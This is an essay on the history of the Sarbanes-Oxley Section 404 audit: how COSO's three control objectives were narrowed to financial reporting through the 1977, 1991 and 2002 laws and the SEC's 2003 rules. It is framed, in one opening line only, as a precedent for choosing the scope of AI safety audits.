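# From COSO's Three Objectives to One: Financial Reporting as the Scope of the Section 404 Audit, and the Choice Facing AI Safety Audits

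## Internal control, COSO's three objectives and the Section 404 audit

Each year the larger companies that report to American securities regulators publish an auditor's opinion on whether their internal control is effective. Internal control means the processes by which an organisation's board, managers and staff seek reasonable assurance that it will meet its objectives. The usual framework for internal control, first published in 1992 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), sorts those objectives into three categories: operations, reporting and compliance. The auditor's opinion covers only reporting, and within reporting only the company's financial statements.

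The legal basis for the opinion is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate accounting scandals. Anyone designing an audit of an AI developer's safety processes will also have to choose its objective, and Section 404 is an example with about twenty years of practice.

### COSO and its definition

COSO is a private body sponsored and funded by five American professional associations: the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors. Its full name refers to the Treadway Commission, a private-sector group that began studying the American financial reporting system in 1985. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, describes the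 origin of COSO's framework in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), the release that put Section 404 into effect. Companies, auditors and legislators had been using "internal control" in different senses, and in 1987 the Treadway Commission recommended that its sponsors bring the definitions together, which led to the 1992 framework.

The executive summary of COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) keeps the core 1992 definition of internal control as a process that the board, management and other staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its objectives. COSO stresses that the process consists of what people do at every level, and that manuals and forms are only part of it. COSO also calls internal control a means to an end, so nobody can judge whether it is effective without first saying which end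 it is meant to serve.

COSO sorts an organisation's objectives into three categories. Operations objectives are about running its activities effectively and efficiently, which includes protecting its resources from loss. Reporting objectives are about producing reliable reports. Compliance objectives are about obeying the laws and regulations that apply to it. In 2013 COSO widened the reporting category from "financial reporting" to "reporting" to include non-financial reports and reports for internal use. The Section 404 audit still covers only financial reporting.

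The categories overlap, but COSO meant people to be able to consider them separately, as an audit of a single objective does. According to the full text of COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, the definition of internal control is broad partly to accommodate subsets, and those who wish may look only at internal control over reporting, or only at controls for legal compliance.

The assurance that internal control can provide depends on the objective. For external reporting and compliance, COSO expects it to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve the objective, because success depends on activities within the organisation's control. Some operations objectives also depend on outside events. COSO's example is an airline that aims to have 90% of its flights depart on time. Hurricanes and snowstorms can prevent this however well the airline is run, so the most its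 controls can provide is reasonable assurance that managers and directors will learn in good time how close the airline is to its target. Management can expect to achieve other operations objectives, such as servicing equipment after every 500 hours of use, in all but unlikely circumstances.

COSO lists "maintaining safe operations", along with market share and return on investment, among the objectives that an organisation cannot always achieve by its own efforts. If that is right, an auditor whose objective was safe operations might have to offer less assurance than one whose objective was reliable financial statements, at least where outside events strongly affect the outcome.

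### Components and objectives

Objectives are what an organisation tries to achieve. COSO separately describes five components, which are what it needs in order to achieve them.

The control environment is the set of standards, structures and values within which everyone works. It includes how the board oversees management, who has authority over what, whom the organisation hires, and what it rewards or punishes. Risk assessment means identifying what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives and judging how much each risk matters. Managers must state the objectives clearly first. Control activities are the specific actions that reduce those risks, such as requiring approvals, reconciling one record against another, and dividing a task between two people so that neither can make or hide an error alone. Information and communication means gathering the information people need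 for these duties and passing it up, down and across the organisation and to outsiders. Monitoring means checking, continuously or periodically, whether all five components are in place and working, and reporting any deficiencies to the people who can correct them.

COSO draws the relation between objectives and components as a cube. The three objectives are its columns, the five components are its rows, and the organisation's divisions and functions form the third dimension. Every row crosses every column, showing that each component serves all three objectives.

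A wholesaler of building supplies might have controls for all three of COSO's objectives. For operations, a mechanic services each forklift after every 500 hours of use. For reporting, staff periodically count the inventory in the warehouse and reconcile the count to the company's books. For compliance, a dispatcher checks that each driver holds a valid licence before a truck leaves the yard. An earlier edition of the *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, written for the general public and published by the Center for Audit Quality, a policy organisation of the American audit profession, gives the inventory count as an example of a control over the existence and accuracy of inventory.

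All three are control activities, so they belong to a single row of the cube. The wholesaler's risk assessment also runs across the columns. It has to cover the chance that a forklift will break down, that the books will overstate the stock and that someone without a license will drive a truck.

Some controls serve all three objectives. COSO's example, from the control environment, is attracting, developing and keeping competent people. A wholesaler that hires carelessly can expect missed services, miscounted stock and unchecked licences. Other controls serve two objectives. If clerks match delivery receipts with suppliers' invoices before anyone authorises payment, the company avoids paying for goods that never arrived and keeps an accurate record of what it owes. The Section 404 audit covers such controls to the extent that reliable financial statements depend on them.

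Each objective also applies across departments. COSO says this of operations objectives, which concern the efficiency and effectiveness of operations wherever they take place, whether in sales, procurement or any other unit. The same holds for reporting. The wholesaler's accountants need to know what happens on the warehouse floor to state its inventory correctly, and an auditor who tests controls over the inventory figure will take an interest in the warehouse too. The auditor does so to judge whether the figure is reliable. How well the warehouse is run is an operations question, even though answering it may involve the same building and staff.

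Choosing one objective thus removes two columns of the cube and leaves all five rows. The rules for the Section 404 audit reflect this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of public companies. Its current standard for this audit, *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to evaluate the control environment, including the integrity of top management and oversight by the company's board. The standard also lists the company's risk assessment process and its monitoring of other controls among the company-wide controls that an auditor may need to test. The auditor examines all of these for their bearing on financial reporting. At the wholesaler, the auditor would ask whether the accountants are competent but ordinarily wouldn't assess the forklift mechanics.

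### The duties of management and of the auditor

Section 404(a) directs the SEC to require an internal control report in a company's annual report. In it, management must state its responsibility for adequate controls over financial reporting and assess how effective those controls were at the end of the financial year. The SEC's 2003 rules call these controls internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), which is a subset of internal control.

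Those rules also require management to state outright whether ICFR is effective; the SEC does not accept a statement that nothing has come to management's attention to suggest it is ineffective. Management must test both the design and the operation of the controls, and keep evidence of the tests. At the wholesaler, testing the design means checking whether the stock count would catch a serious error if staff followed the procedure, and testing the operation means checking whether they did follow it. Asking the staff is generally not enough. The auditor may help management document its controls, but management cannot delegate the assessment to the auditor.

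Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment as part of the same engagement. Read literally, those words might mean only that the auditor reviews how management reached its conclusion. *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, a personal guide written by a PCAOB board member in 2006, acknowledges that some people challenged any wider reading. It responds by citing Section 103 of the same Act, which requires the auditor to report the scope and findings of its own testing. Accordingly, AS 2201 has the auditor give an opinion on the effectiveness of ICFR itself.

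The guide describes a procedure that the audit standard of that time required. Auditors had to follow at least one transaction from each significant class through the company's books, from its beginning, such as a customer's order, to the financial statements. At each step they looked for places where a material misstatement could arise. What they learned also helped them audit the financial statements, which is one reason the same firm audits both the controls and the statements.

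Section 404(a) applies to far more companies than 404(b). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) explains that only "accelerated" and "large accelerated" filers need the auditor's attestation. These are broadly companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, is at least $75 million, though some with low revenue don't count. Congress exempted smaller companies in 2010 and "emerging growth companies" in 2012. A company can keep that second status for up to five years after it first sells shares to the public. The SEC document, a May 2026 proposal, would exempt many more companies.

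### Attestation, criteria, reasonable assurance and material weakness

An attestation is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on a subject, or on another party's statement about it, measured against stated criteria. Under Section 404, management states whether ICFR is effective, and the auditor gathers evidence to test that statement.

Criteria are the benchmarks for that measurement. Without them, each company could mean something different by "effective", and investors could not compare reports. The SEC first proposed borrowing its definition of internal control from an existing auditing standard, but several commenters objected that the standard gave managers no way to judge whether their controls were effective. The final rules therefore require management to use a suitable, recognised framework from a body that has followed due process, including distributing it widely for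 public comment.

A suitable framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, include every factor that would alter the conclusion, and be relevant to ICFR. The SEC found that COSO's framework met these conditions but did not require companies to use it, and named a Canadian and a British framework as other suitable examples. AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same framework as management. When a company uses COSO's framework, its criteria come from a document about three objectives, but the law and the SEC's rules determine which of the three the auditor considers.

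Reasonable assurance is a level of confidence short of certainty. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) cites the securities laws, which define it as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. Certainty is out of reach because people make mistakes, controls cost money, and employees can collude or senior managers can override the rules. The company's controls give reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable, and the auditor seeks reasonable assurance about whether those controls have a material weakness. A favourable opinion therefore leaves room for error in both the controls and the auditor's examination.

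A material weakness is a deficiency in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of the financial statements will not be prevented or detected. Auditors and managers weigh how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, and there is no purely numerical cut-off. The PCAOB board member's guide gives the example of an employee who earns commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement and reconciles the bank account. Another example is accounting staff who lack the expertise to prepare accurate statements.

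Management and the auditor cannot call ICFR effective if there is even one material weakness, even if no misstatement has occurred. A company can receive a clean opinion on its financial statements and disclose a material weakness in the same year, since the auditor may have found errors that the company corrected before it filed. Investors still have reason to care about the weakness, because the company also publishes unaudited quarterly figures that depend on its own controls.

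Under the definition of a material weakness, the seriousness of a deficiency depends only on the misstatement it could cause in the financial statements. The auditor might well find a material weakness if the wholesaler's staff stopped counting its stock. If its mechanic stopped servicing the forklifts, someone could be badly hurt, but the auditor could still conclude that ICFR was effective, provided that the controls over recording the resulting costs and liabilities worked.

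## How financial reporting was separated from other controls before 2002

The Section 404 audit covers a wholesaler's stock count but not its forklift servicing. Accountants drew this line decades before Sarbanes-Oxley to decide which of a company's controls they had to consider before giving an opinion on its financial statements. Congress later used much the same line in a law prompted by illegal corporate payments and, with an important addition, in a law prompted by bank failures.

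### Accounting controls and administrative controls

For a long time, few people besides accountants used the term "internal control". According to the SEC's 2003 release, internal control became important to accountants as auditors moved from testing transactions and account balances in detail to testing samples. An auditor who works from samples needs some idea of how carefully the company keeps the rest of its records, so auditors looked at the controls first. If a control was sound and in use, they could rely on it and test fewer transactions; otherwise they tested more. At the wholesaler, an auditor who trusted the staff's stock count might recount a few shelves, while one who didn't might have to recount most of the warehouse. The SEC wrote the practice into its rules in 1941.

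In 1949 the American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national association, published a report that defined internal control much more widely. The definition covered how a company organised itself and every coordinated method it used for any of four purposes: protecting its assets, making sure that its accounting data were accurate and reliable, improving "operational efficiency", and getting people to follow management's policies. The forklift servicing would have counted because it promotes efficiency, and the check on drivers' licences would have counted if management had made it a policy. The definition did not mention the law. Its closest equivalent to COSO's compliance objective was adherence to management's policies, which a company can follow while breaking the law.

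This definition suited managers better than auditors. The wholesaler's managers have reason to care about all four purposes, while an auditor of its financial statements needs to know about the controls that affect the figures. An auditor who had to consider "internal control" in the full 1949 sense might seem to owe an opinion on how well the warehouse was run. The SEC notes that early definitions of the term were mainly meant to mark out the part of internal control that an auditor should consider, and that they left auditors without the guidance they wanted.

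Later definitions therefore separated "internal accounting controls", which were relevant to an audit, from "administrative controls", which covered the rest. This division followed from the auditor's task and did not rank controls by their importance to the company, its staff or the public. Administrative controls could include, for example, those that protected warehouse workers from serious injury.

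Under this scheme, safeguarding assets was part of internal accounting control, and the profession's *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1* treated it as a primary objective alongside reliable records. The place of safeguarding came into dispute after the profession revised the scheme in 1988.

### The accounting controls that Congress required in 1977

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made the auditors' category of controls a legal requirement. In 1973 the Watergate Special Prosecutor's work began to reveal that companies were using corporate funds for illegal political contributions. The SEC investigated and found that undisclosed questionable or illegal payments were widespread, in the United States and abroad. In May 1976 it reported to the Senate banking committee and recommended, among other things, legislation to make corporate books more accurate and audits more reliable.

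For the text, Congress went to the accountants. It took the control provisions of *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1* and applied them to companies that report to the SEC. Each company must maintain a system of internal accounting controls that gives reasonable assurance of four things:

- Employees carry out transactions only as management has authorised, generally or specifically.
- The company records transactions as necessary to prepare financial statements under the applicable accounting rules and to "maintain accountability for assets".
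- People have access to assets only as management has authorised.
- The company compares its records of its assets with the assets themselves at reasonable intervals, and acts on any differences.

The wholesaler's stock count falls under the last of these, and a locked yard falls under the third. The forklift servicing and the licence check fall under none of them.

Although illegal payments prompted the Act, it did not require controls for obeying the law. It banned the bribery of foreign officials separately, and its control provisions addressed bribery through companies' accounting. A company that authorises and records every payment will find it hard to pay a bribe in secret. But managers give the authorisation, so the first assurance does little to stop an improper payment that senior managers approve. The company then has to depend on accurate records to bring the payment to light.

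The Act required companies to have these controls, but it did not require managers to publish an assessment of them or auditors to give an opinion on them.

Public reporting had already been proposed. *The Accounting Profession* (1996), a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, lists two proposals from this period. In October 1976, a House subcommittee under John Moss made recommendations on how companies should evaluate and report on their internal control systems. In 1978, the Cohen Commission, which the accountants' own institute had appointed to study the gap between what the public expected of auditors and what auditors did, recommended expanding the audit function beyond the financial statements.

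The Treadway Commission returned to the idea in 1987. It wanted management to publish a report accepting responsibility for internal controls and assessing their effectiveness, and the SEC proposed a rule to require one. Herdman's *The GAO follows up on Treadway recommendations* describes how Congressman John Dingell asked GAO to track the commission's recommendations for a year. In March 1989, GAO endorsed the SEC's proposal and added that auditors should review management's report and report on it themselves. This was close to what Section 404 later required, but GAO did not ask for legislation at that point, and the SEC never adopted the rule.

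### The end of the two labels in 1988

In 1988 the accountants' institute, by then called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), dropped the distinction between accounting and administrative controls. *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 55* referred instead to a single "internal control structure" made up of the control environment, the accounting system and control procedures. It also expanded auditors' responsibility for considering controls in financial statement audits.

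In practice the boundary stayed roughly where it had been. According to GAO's *Accounting and Auditing Reforms Urgently Needed* (1991), auditors working under the new standard had to understand the controls relevant to planning the audit and establish that the company had put them into operation. They had to test a control thoroughly only if they meant to rely on it and it was directly related and material to the financial statements. If they could reach an opinion by testing the account balances directly, they could leave even the accounting controls untested. GAO, still using the old terms, observed that administrative controls, including those meant to keep a bank within the law, might go untested because they had no direct connection to the financial statements.

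The larger change was to safeguarding, which, according to the SEC, went from a primary objective to one item within control procedures, with secured facilities and authorised access to computer files as examples. The 1977 Act still required companies to control access to their assets, so the professional definition no longer matched the statute as closely.

### The bank failures and the banking Act of 1991

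A run of bank failures gave GAO its strongest argument for a wider audit. In 1988 and 1989, 427 American banks failed, and the fund that insured their depositors was running low. In its 1991 study, GAO examined 39 of the failed banks, which it expected to cost the fund $8.9 billion. It compared what the banks' managers had reported with what regulators found, before and after the banks failed.

Regulators had said that serious internal control problems contributed significantly to the failure of 33 of the 39 banks. They faulted the directors at 21 and reported serious or continuous breaches of law or regulation at 13. About nine in ten had weak loan management, such as lax lending, missing appraisals, and loan policies that were missing or ignored. At one bank, a director and majority shareholder defied a regulator's order to stop draining capital into a mortgage company he controlled. GAO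 attributed 87% of the estimated loss there to him. Four banks paid dividends while losing money.

Many of these problems also distorted the banks' figures. GAO found that 22 of the 39 had filed misstated quarterly reports with their regulators. One bank had set aside $213,000 for losses on $147 million of loans, but regulators put the actual losses at $42 million. GAO blamed accounting rules as well as controls. The rules let managers put off recognising a loss until it was "probable", so a bank could follow them and still look much healthier than it was.

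A study of failed banks cannot show how many healthy banks had the same weaknesses. The examiners' files also recorded a bank's problems and not its strengths. The figure of 33 in 39 is therefore good evidence that poor controls accompanied failure, but weaker evidence of how many failures better controls would have prevented. GAO claimed only that, with better controls, the banks might have survived or failed at less cost.

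In its study, GAO considered the 1977 Act's four assurances a suitable basic standard for banks, but acknowledged that they would have inhibited only some of the practices it had found. The requirement that transactions follow management's authorisation had the widest reach. If a bank's directors had set limits on risky lending, a control that enforced authorisation could bring unusual loans to their attention, and an auditor who tested it might notice loans without a proper credit analysis. Such a control would therefore be of little use where the directors had approved the risky lending themselves.

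Bank auditors designed their work to detect illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the financial statements. They did not have to review a bank's controls over compliance or test whether it was complying with particular safety and soundness laws, which were meant to keep banks from taking dangerous risks. GAO pointed out that accountants who audited government bodies already followed standards that required public reports on both accounting controls and legal compliance. It expected that managers who knew they would have to disclose a weakness publicly would try to correct it first.

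GAO therefore asked Congress to require banks to maintain controls like those in the 1977 Act, and to require their managers to report publicly every year on whether the banks had done so. It also asked Congress to require independent accountants to audit both the accounting controls and compliance with the safety and soundness laws. In COSO's later terms, GAO wanted the audit to cover the reporting objective and part of the compliance objective.

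Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991, eight months after the study appeared. Section 112 required bank management to report annually to regulators. Management had to state its responsibility for the bank's financial statements, for "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting", and for complying with the safety and soundness laws that regulators designated. It also had to assess how effective the financial reporting controls were at the end of the year and whether the bank had complied with the designated laws.

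The bank's independent accountant had to attest to management's assertions about internal control, much as auditors now do under Section 404(b). For compliance, the accountant had to carry out procedures agreed with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, to determine how far the bank had obeyed the designated laws. Such work is usually narrower than an audit, because the accountant performs a set list of checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion on whether the organisation complies overall.

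The FDIC narrowed the compliance part further in its regulations. It applied the requirements to institutions with at least $500 million in assets and designated only two groups of laws, those on loans to insiders and those restricting dividends. Both matched abuses in GAO's study, where directors had lent to insiders and paid themselves dividends from failing banks. An accountant can also check compliance with these laws without judging the quality of the bank's lending, by comparing a loan to a director with a legal limit, or a dividend with the profits available to pay it. Judging whether a bank's loans are too risky is harder, and bad loans caused much of the 39 banks' losses.

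### COSO's single definition and its limit on public reports

COSO published its framework in September 1992, while the FDIC was still working on its regulations. COSO thought that laws and regulations added to the confusion over what "internal control" meant when they used the term without clearly defining it. It offered its single definition to resolve that confusion.

COSO's definition reversed the division of the post-war decades by bringing operations, financial reporting and compliance together under the term "internal control", as the 1949 definition had done with efficiency, accounting and policy. Compliance with the law now had its own category. COSO also moved safeguarding, classing the protection of resources against loss mainly as an operations objective. It reasoned that a fence around the inventory does little to make the annual accounts accurate if a physical count would reveal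 any theft.

COSO again separated financial reporting from other controls in its guidance on public reports. It described the third of the framework's four volumes, *Reporting to External Parties*, as supplementary guidance for organisations that already reported publicly on internal control "over preparation of their published financial statements", or were considering it. Published statements included interim and condensed statements, and figures taken from them, as in earnings releases. The volume gave no comparable guidance for public reports on operations or compliance with the law. COSO also did not call on companies to publish a report on internal control.

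This limit came partly from the project's origin. The Treadway Commission studied fraudulent financial reporting, and it had asked for the management report as part of that work. When GAO objected, COSO's chairman, Robert May, gave another reason. He wrote that COSO had set out to supply a common definition and a standard of measurement, and that promoting public reports on a wide range of controls was "not why COSO undertook this project".

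COSO's test of effectiveness may have been another obstacle to a public report on operations. For operations, it required only reasonable assurance that directors and managers knew how close the organisation was to its goals, as in the airline example, so a company could pass while missing most of its targets. An investor who read that a company's operational controls were "effective" could easily conclude that its operations were going well. The test for financial reporting is closer to what an outsider wants to know, which is whether the company prepares its published statements reliably.

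### GAO's objections and the 1994 addendum

GAO made six criticisms of COSO in *Comments on Treadway Commission's Report on Internal Controls*, published on 30 October 1992. COSO had not advocated public reporting on controls over financial reporting, and had failed to encourage companies to evaluate their controls over compliance with laws and regulations. It had excluded the safeguarding of assets from financial reporting controls and had not recognised how important external auditors could be in evaluating controls. It had also given no specific guidance on how an audit committee could be effective, and had encouraged only limited reporting of deficiencies.

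The timing was connected to the banking Act. The FDIC's proposed regulations cited COSO's framework as an example of acceptable standards for internal control, so COSO's categories could determine what bank managers assessed and what accountants attested to. GAO's letter to May, from Assistant Comptroller General Donald Chapin, was part of a filing with the FDIC on those regulations. FEI's *The name of the GAO's game is more legislation* quotes the exchange. Chapin wrote that COSO's report did nothing to advance corporate governance and might even lead managers to give less attention to internal controls. May replied that COSO had done exactly what the Treadway Commission asked, and that it was "entirely inappropriate" to attack its work for not reflecting one organisation's priorities.

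The article is a partisan account. FEI, the financial executives' association, was one of COSO's sponsors, and the article's main source, Gaylen Larson, chaired the council that advised COSO on the project. Larson said that GAO wanted to expand the external auditor's role in examining controls and saw COSO's report as a threat to that aim. His first claim is fair, since GAO had openly asked for such a role in 1991. The article also presents GAO as trying to push internal controls "beyond financial reporting and into operations". This fits less well with GAO's list of objections, in which GAO asked for attention to legal compliance and safeguarding, not for an audit of efficiency or profitability. Safeguarding counted as operations mainly because COSO had just classified it that way.

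COSO had included compliance in internal control and had said that anyone could evaluate it separately. GAO wanted COSO to urge companies to do so, and the two disagreed more about this than about the definition. May could reasonably answer that a body set up to define a term had no obligation to promote its use, and COSO did not change its position.

Safeguarding was different because GAO could point to a statute, the 1977 Act, which required companies to control access to their assets and to compare the assets with the records. A management report based on COSO's financial reporting category could leave out some of those controls, and readers might wrongly assume it covered everything the Act required. According to the SEC, others shared GAO's concern.

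COSO conceded this point in May 1994 in an addendum to the reporting volume, COSO's *Internal Control* (1994). The addendum left the 1992 definition unchanged, but according to the SEC, COSO now accepted that the 1977 Act covered certain safeguarding controls and that some readers of a management report would reasonably expect it to cover them. COSO therefore defined a further category of controls that companies could cover in their public reports: those that give reasonable assurance of preventing, or detecting in good time, any "unauthorized acquisition, use or disposition" of assets that could materially affect the financial statements. The SEC copied this definition into its 2003 rules.

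The definition moved only part of safeguarding back into financial reporting controls. It covers controls against a thief who empties the wholesaler's yard over several months. A manager who buys a warehouse of roofing tiles that nobody wants may lose the company just as much, but if the manager had authority to make the purchase, controls against it remain operations controls. Controls against small thefts are also excluded, because those thefts could not materially affect the financial statements. COSO made no similar concession to GAO's objection about legal compliance.

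### The narrower scope by 2002

The accounting profession also limited its own standard to financial reporting. In 1993 it issued an attestation standard for accountants who reported on management's assertions about internal control. *Management's Report on Internal Control, and the Accountant's Response* (Aldridge and Colbert, 1994) gives the standard's title as "Reporting on an Entity's Internal Control Structure over Financial Reporting".

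Two years later the AICPA brought COSO's definition into the standards for auditing financial statements. The AICPA's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit* lists all three objectives but says that not all of them, or their related controls, are relevant to such an audit. It gives examples of controls that an auditor ordinarily need not consider, such as those over compliance with health and safety regulations or over decisions about product prices and research spending. Controls over operations or compliance become relevant when they bear on data that the auditor uses. For example, an auditor might use production statistics to check whether reported sales are plausible, or rely on the company's compliance with income tax law to verify its tax charge. This is much the same as the distinction between accounting and administrative controls, expressed in COSO's terms.

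Congress then removed most of what had made the 1991 banking Act broader. The Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1996 repealed the provision under which accountants checked banks' compliance with the designated laws. The 1996 Act consisted largely of measures to reduce banks' regulatory costs, including the cost of this work. Accountants had been doing the work for several years, so the repeal does not prove it was impossible or useless. Managers of large banks still had to report on both financial reporting controls and compliance with the designated laws, but accountants now attested only to the part on financial reporting controls.

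Six years later Congress wrote Section 404 in language very close to that of the banking Act, including the phrase "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". But Section 404 left out the assessment of compliance with designated laws that the banking Act still required of bank managers, so it gave most public companies only the duty to report on their financial reporting controls.

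## Why the SEC left operational and compliance controls out of the audit

Section 404 required the SEC to write the rules for management's report, which meant defining the controls the report would cover. The SEC could have adopted COSO's whole definition of internal control, and a few commenters wanted an even broader one. In June 2003 the SEC limited its rules to financial reporting and gave three reasons. It read Section 404 as focused on financial reporting, many commenters had warned that even a narrow definition would be costly, and auditors had traditionally not examined other controls. It did not say that operational and compliance controls were unimportant or impossible to audit.

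### The wording of the Act

Three sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bear on the question, and Congress worded each differently. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report, and refers simply to "internal controls". Section 404 uses the longer phrase "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". Section 103 sets out what the PCAOB's standards must require of auditors. It omits "for financial reporting", but it lists what the auditor must evaluate:

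- whether the company's records accurately and fairly reflect, in reasonable detail, its transactions and what it does with its assets;
- whether its controls give reasonable assurance that it records transactions as necessary to prepare financial statements under the accounting rules, and that it receives and spends money only as management and directors have authorised.

On its own, the phrase in Section 404 is slightly ambiguous, because "for financial reporting" could describe only the procedures and leave "internal control structure" unlimited. Section 103 makes that reading hard to defend, because everything on its list concerns a company's books or the authority to receive and spend its money.

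Section 103 also requires the auditor to describe "any material noncompliance" found in the testing. The SEC's summary of the section does not specify noncompliance with what. Even if the phrase includes breaches of the law, it covers only those the auditor finds while testing these controls and does not require the auditor to look for others.

The 1991 banking Act required bank managers to assess compliance, and the absence of such a requirement from Section 404 also supports the narrow reading. Congress may have decided against such a requirement, thought it suitable only for banks, or not considered it. When the SEC explained its reading of Section 404, it cited no committee report or debate that would show which.

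### The 2002 proposal and the comments on it

The SEC's proposed rules of October 2002 already limited management's report to "internal controls and procedures for financial reporting". The proposal defined these as controls over preparing financial statements for outsiders, as described in the AICPA's auditing standard. The SEC knew that the AICPA had taken its definition from COSO, but considered the AICPA's version more formal and easier to obtain.

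The SEC received more than 200 letters on the whole proposal, which also covered codes of ethics and financial experts on audit committees. Only 61 of the writers addressed Section 404, including, by the SEC's list, 24 trade and professional associations, 11 companies and five accounting firms. Many of these would have to do the work Section 404 required or pay for it, or represented people who would. The SEC reported that investors supported its approach and that some wanted companies to disclose more.

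Of the 25 commenters who discussed the definition, 11 broadly agreed with it and 14 opposed it, but most of the objections did not concern the audit's narrow scope. Two opponents found the definition too complex. Several preferred to cite COSO directly, since the auditing standard gave managers no test of effectiveness, and several wanted the name "internal control over financial reporting", which auditors already used. The count is rough because the SEC's notes list the AICPA, the Institute of Internal Auditors and Compass Bancshares, a bank holding company, both among the supporters and among the opponents who wanted the different name.

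Only a few commenters asked the SEC to widen the scope to include corporate governance and enterprise risk management, which is how a company handles all its major risks. Paul Walker, an accountant at the University of Virginia, wrote that a management report on financial reporting controls alone was not valuable enough. He called the SEC's approach outdated and pointed to the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which he believed was already trying to report on companies' governance. The SEC agreed that risk management and governance were important objectives but kept the scope to financial reporting.

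### The definition of 2003

The SEC's final definition of ICFR follows COSO's definition of internal control. It describes a process that the board, management and other staff carry out to give reasonable assurance, and adds that the chief executive and chief financial officer must design the process or supervise its design. COSO's definition refers to objectives in all three categories, but the SEC limited its own to reliable financial reporting and the preparation of financial statements for external purposes under the accounting rules. Those statements include the ones a company prepares for its regulators.

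Three clauses then list what the process includes. The first covers records that reflect the company's transactions and assets accurately and in reasonable detail, such as the wholesaler's ledger of goods entering and leaving its yard.

The second covers the recording of transactions for the financial statements and the authorisation of receipts and spending. If a branch manager at the wholesaler buys a truck without permission and the accountants record it correctly, the statements are accurate but an authorisation control has failed. Both clauses closely follow the wording of Section 103, which the SEC used so that managers would assess the same matters that the auditor had to evaluate.

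The third clause repeats COSO's 1994 definition of safeguarding assets, which Section 103 does not include. The SEC added it because companies might otherwise have disagreed about whether safeguarding counted, and because companies reporting under Section 404 also had to obey the 1977 Act.

In its explanation of the rule, but not in the definition itself, the SEC said that ICFR did not include the parts of COSO's definition about effective and efficient operations or compliance with laws and regulations. It made one exception, for laws and regulations "directly related to the preparation of financial statements", such as its own financial reporting requirements.

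The exception adds very little, because compliance with the rules on preparing financial statements is already part of reliable reporting. A company that breaks those rules will usually produce statements that are wrong or incomplete. At the wholesaler, ICFR includes a control that keeps the accounts in the form the SEC requires, but not the check on drivers' licences.

In the certification that officers must sign under Section 302, the SEC also replaced the Act's broadest term, an unqualified "internal controls", with ICFR. Officers now certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious deficiencies likely to affect the company's ability to report financial information. They must also disclose any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in ICFR.

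### Disclosure controls, which the auditor does not test

The SEC used Section 302 to create a second category of controls, "disclosure controls and procedures". These are meant to ensure that a company records, processes and reports, on time, whatever it must disclose in its filings, and that the information reaches senior managers soon enough for them to decide what to disclose. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that the SEC distinguished this new term from the accounting controls that companies had been subject to for decades. The SEC had already proposed both an officers' certification and a duty to maintain supporting procedures in June 2002, about six weeks before the President signed the Act, according to its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002).

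Disclosure controls also cover non-financial information. For example, the 2002 proposal would require an annual report to say whether the company has a code of ethics for its senior officers. That statement does not affect any figure in the accounts, but the company would need a procedure to make sure that the report included it and that it was true.

Many commenters could not tell disclosure controls from internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The SEC replied that the two overlap substantially but that neither contains the other. Controls over recording transactions belong to both. A rule that two people must sign every large cheque can be part of ICFR because it protects the company's assets. The company may reasonably decide, however, that the rule is not a disclosure control.

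Every quarter, management must evaluate the company's disclosure controls, which cover a wide range of information, and the officers publish their conclusion. The auditor's attestation under Section 404(b) covers only internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), so no auditor has to test the disclosure controls outside that scope.

Even these controls concern what a company reports, not whether it runs safely or obeys the law. If one of the wholesaler's trucks causes a serious accident, good disclosure controls will inform the people who write the annual report, but those controls don't include checking drivers' licences.

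### Whether the Act required a narrow definition

The SEC said its most important reason for leaving operational and compliance controls out of the audit was that Section 404 focuses on financial reporting. This is a sound reading of the Act, supported by the words "for financial reporting", the list in Section 103 and the absence of a compliance provision.

It is less complete as an explanation, because the SEC went beyond the Act's minimum elsewhere in the same rulemaking. Section 406, which deals with compliance in a modest way, requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why. The code must promote honest conduct, full disclosure and compliance with government rules and regulations. The SEC proposed to extend the requirement to the chief executive, add "laws" to the rules and regulations, and require the code to provide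 for reporting violations internally and holding people accountable for them. It also proposed that companies publish the code, which Section 406 did not require. The Act required companies to disclose only whether their audit committees had a financial expert, and the SEC proposed that they also disclose the experts' number and names.

A defender of the SEC could answer that these additions required only a few sentences and an attached document from a company. A wider definition of ICFR would have been a much larger step, because Section 404(b) would have obliged auditors to test and report on everything it covered. A regulator can reasonably want clearer authority from Congress before taking that step.

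But the SEC also proposed a costly addition. It first proposed that managers evaluate their financial reporting controls in full every quarter, although Section 404 required only an annual assessment. Of the 25 commenters on this point, 21 objected, many because of the cost and some because it went beyond Section 404. After these objections, the SEC required quarterly evaluation only of changes that had materially affected the controls or were reasonably likely to do so.

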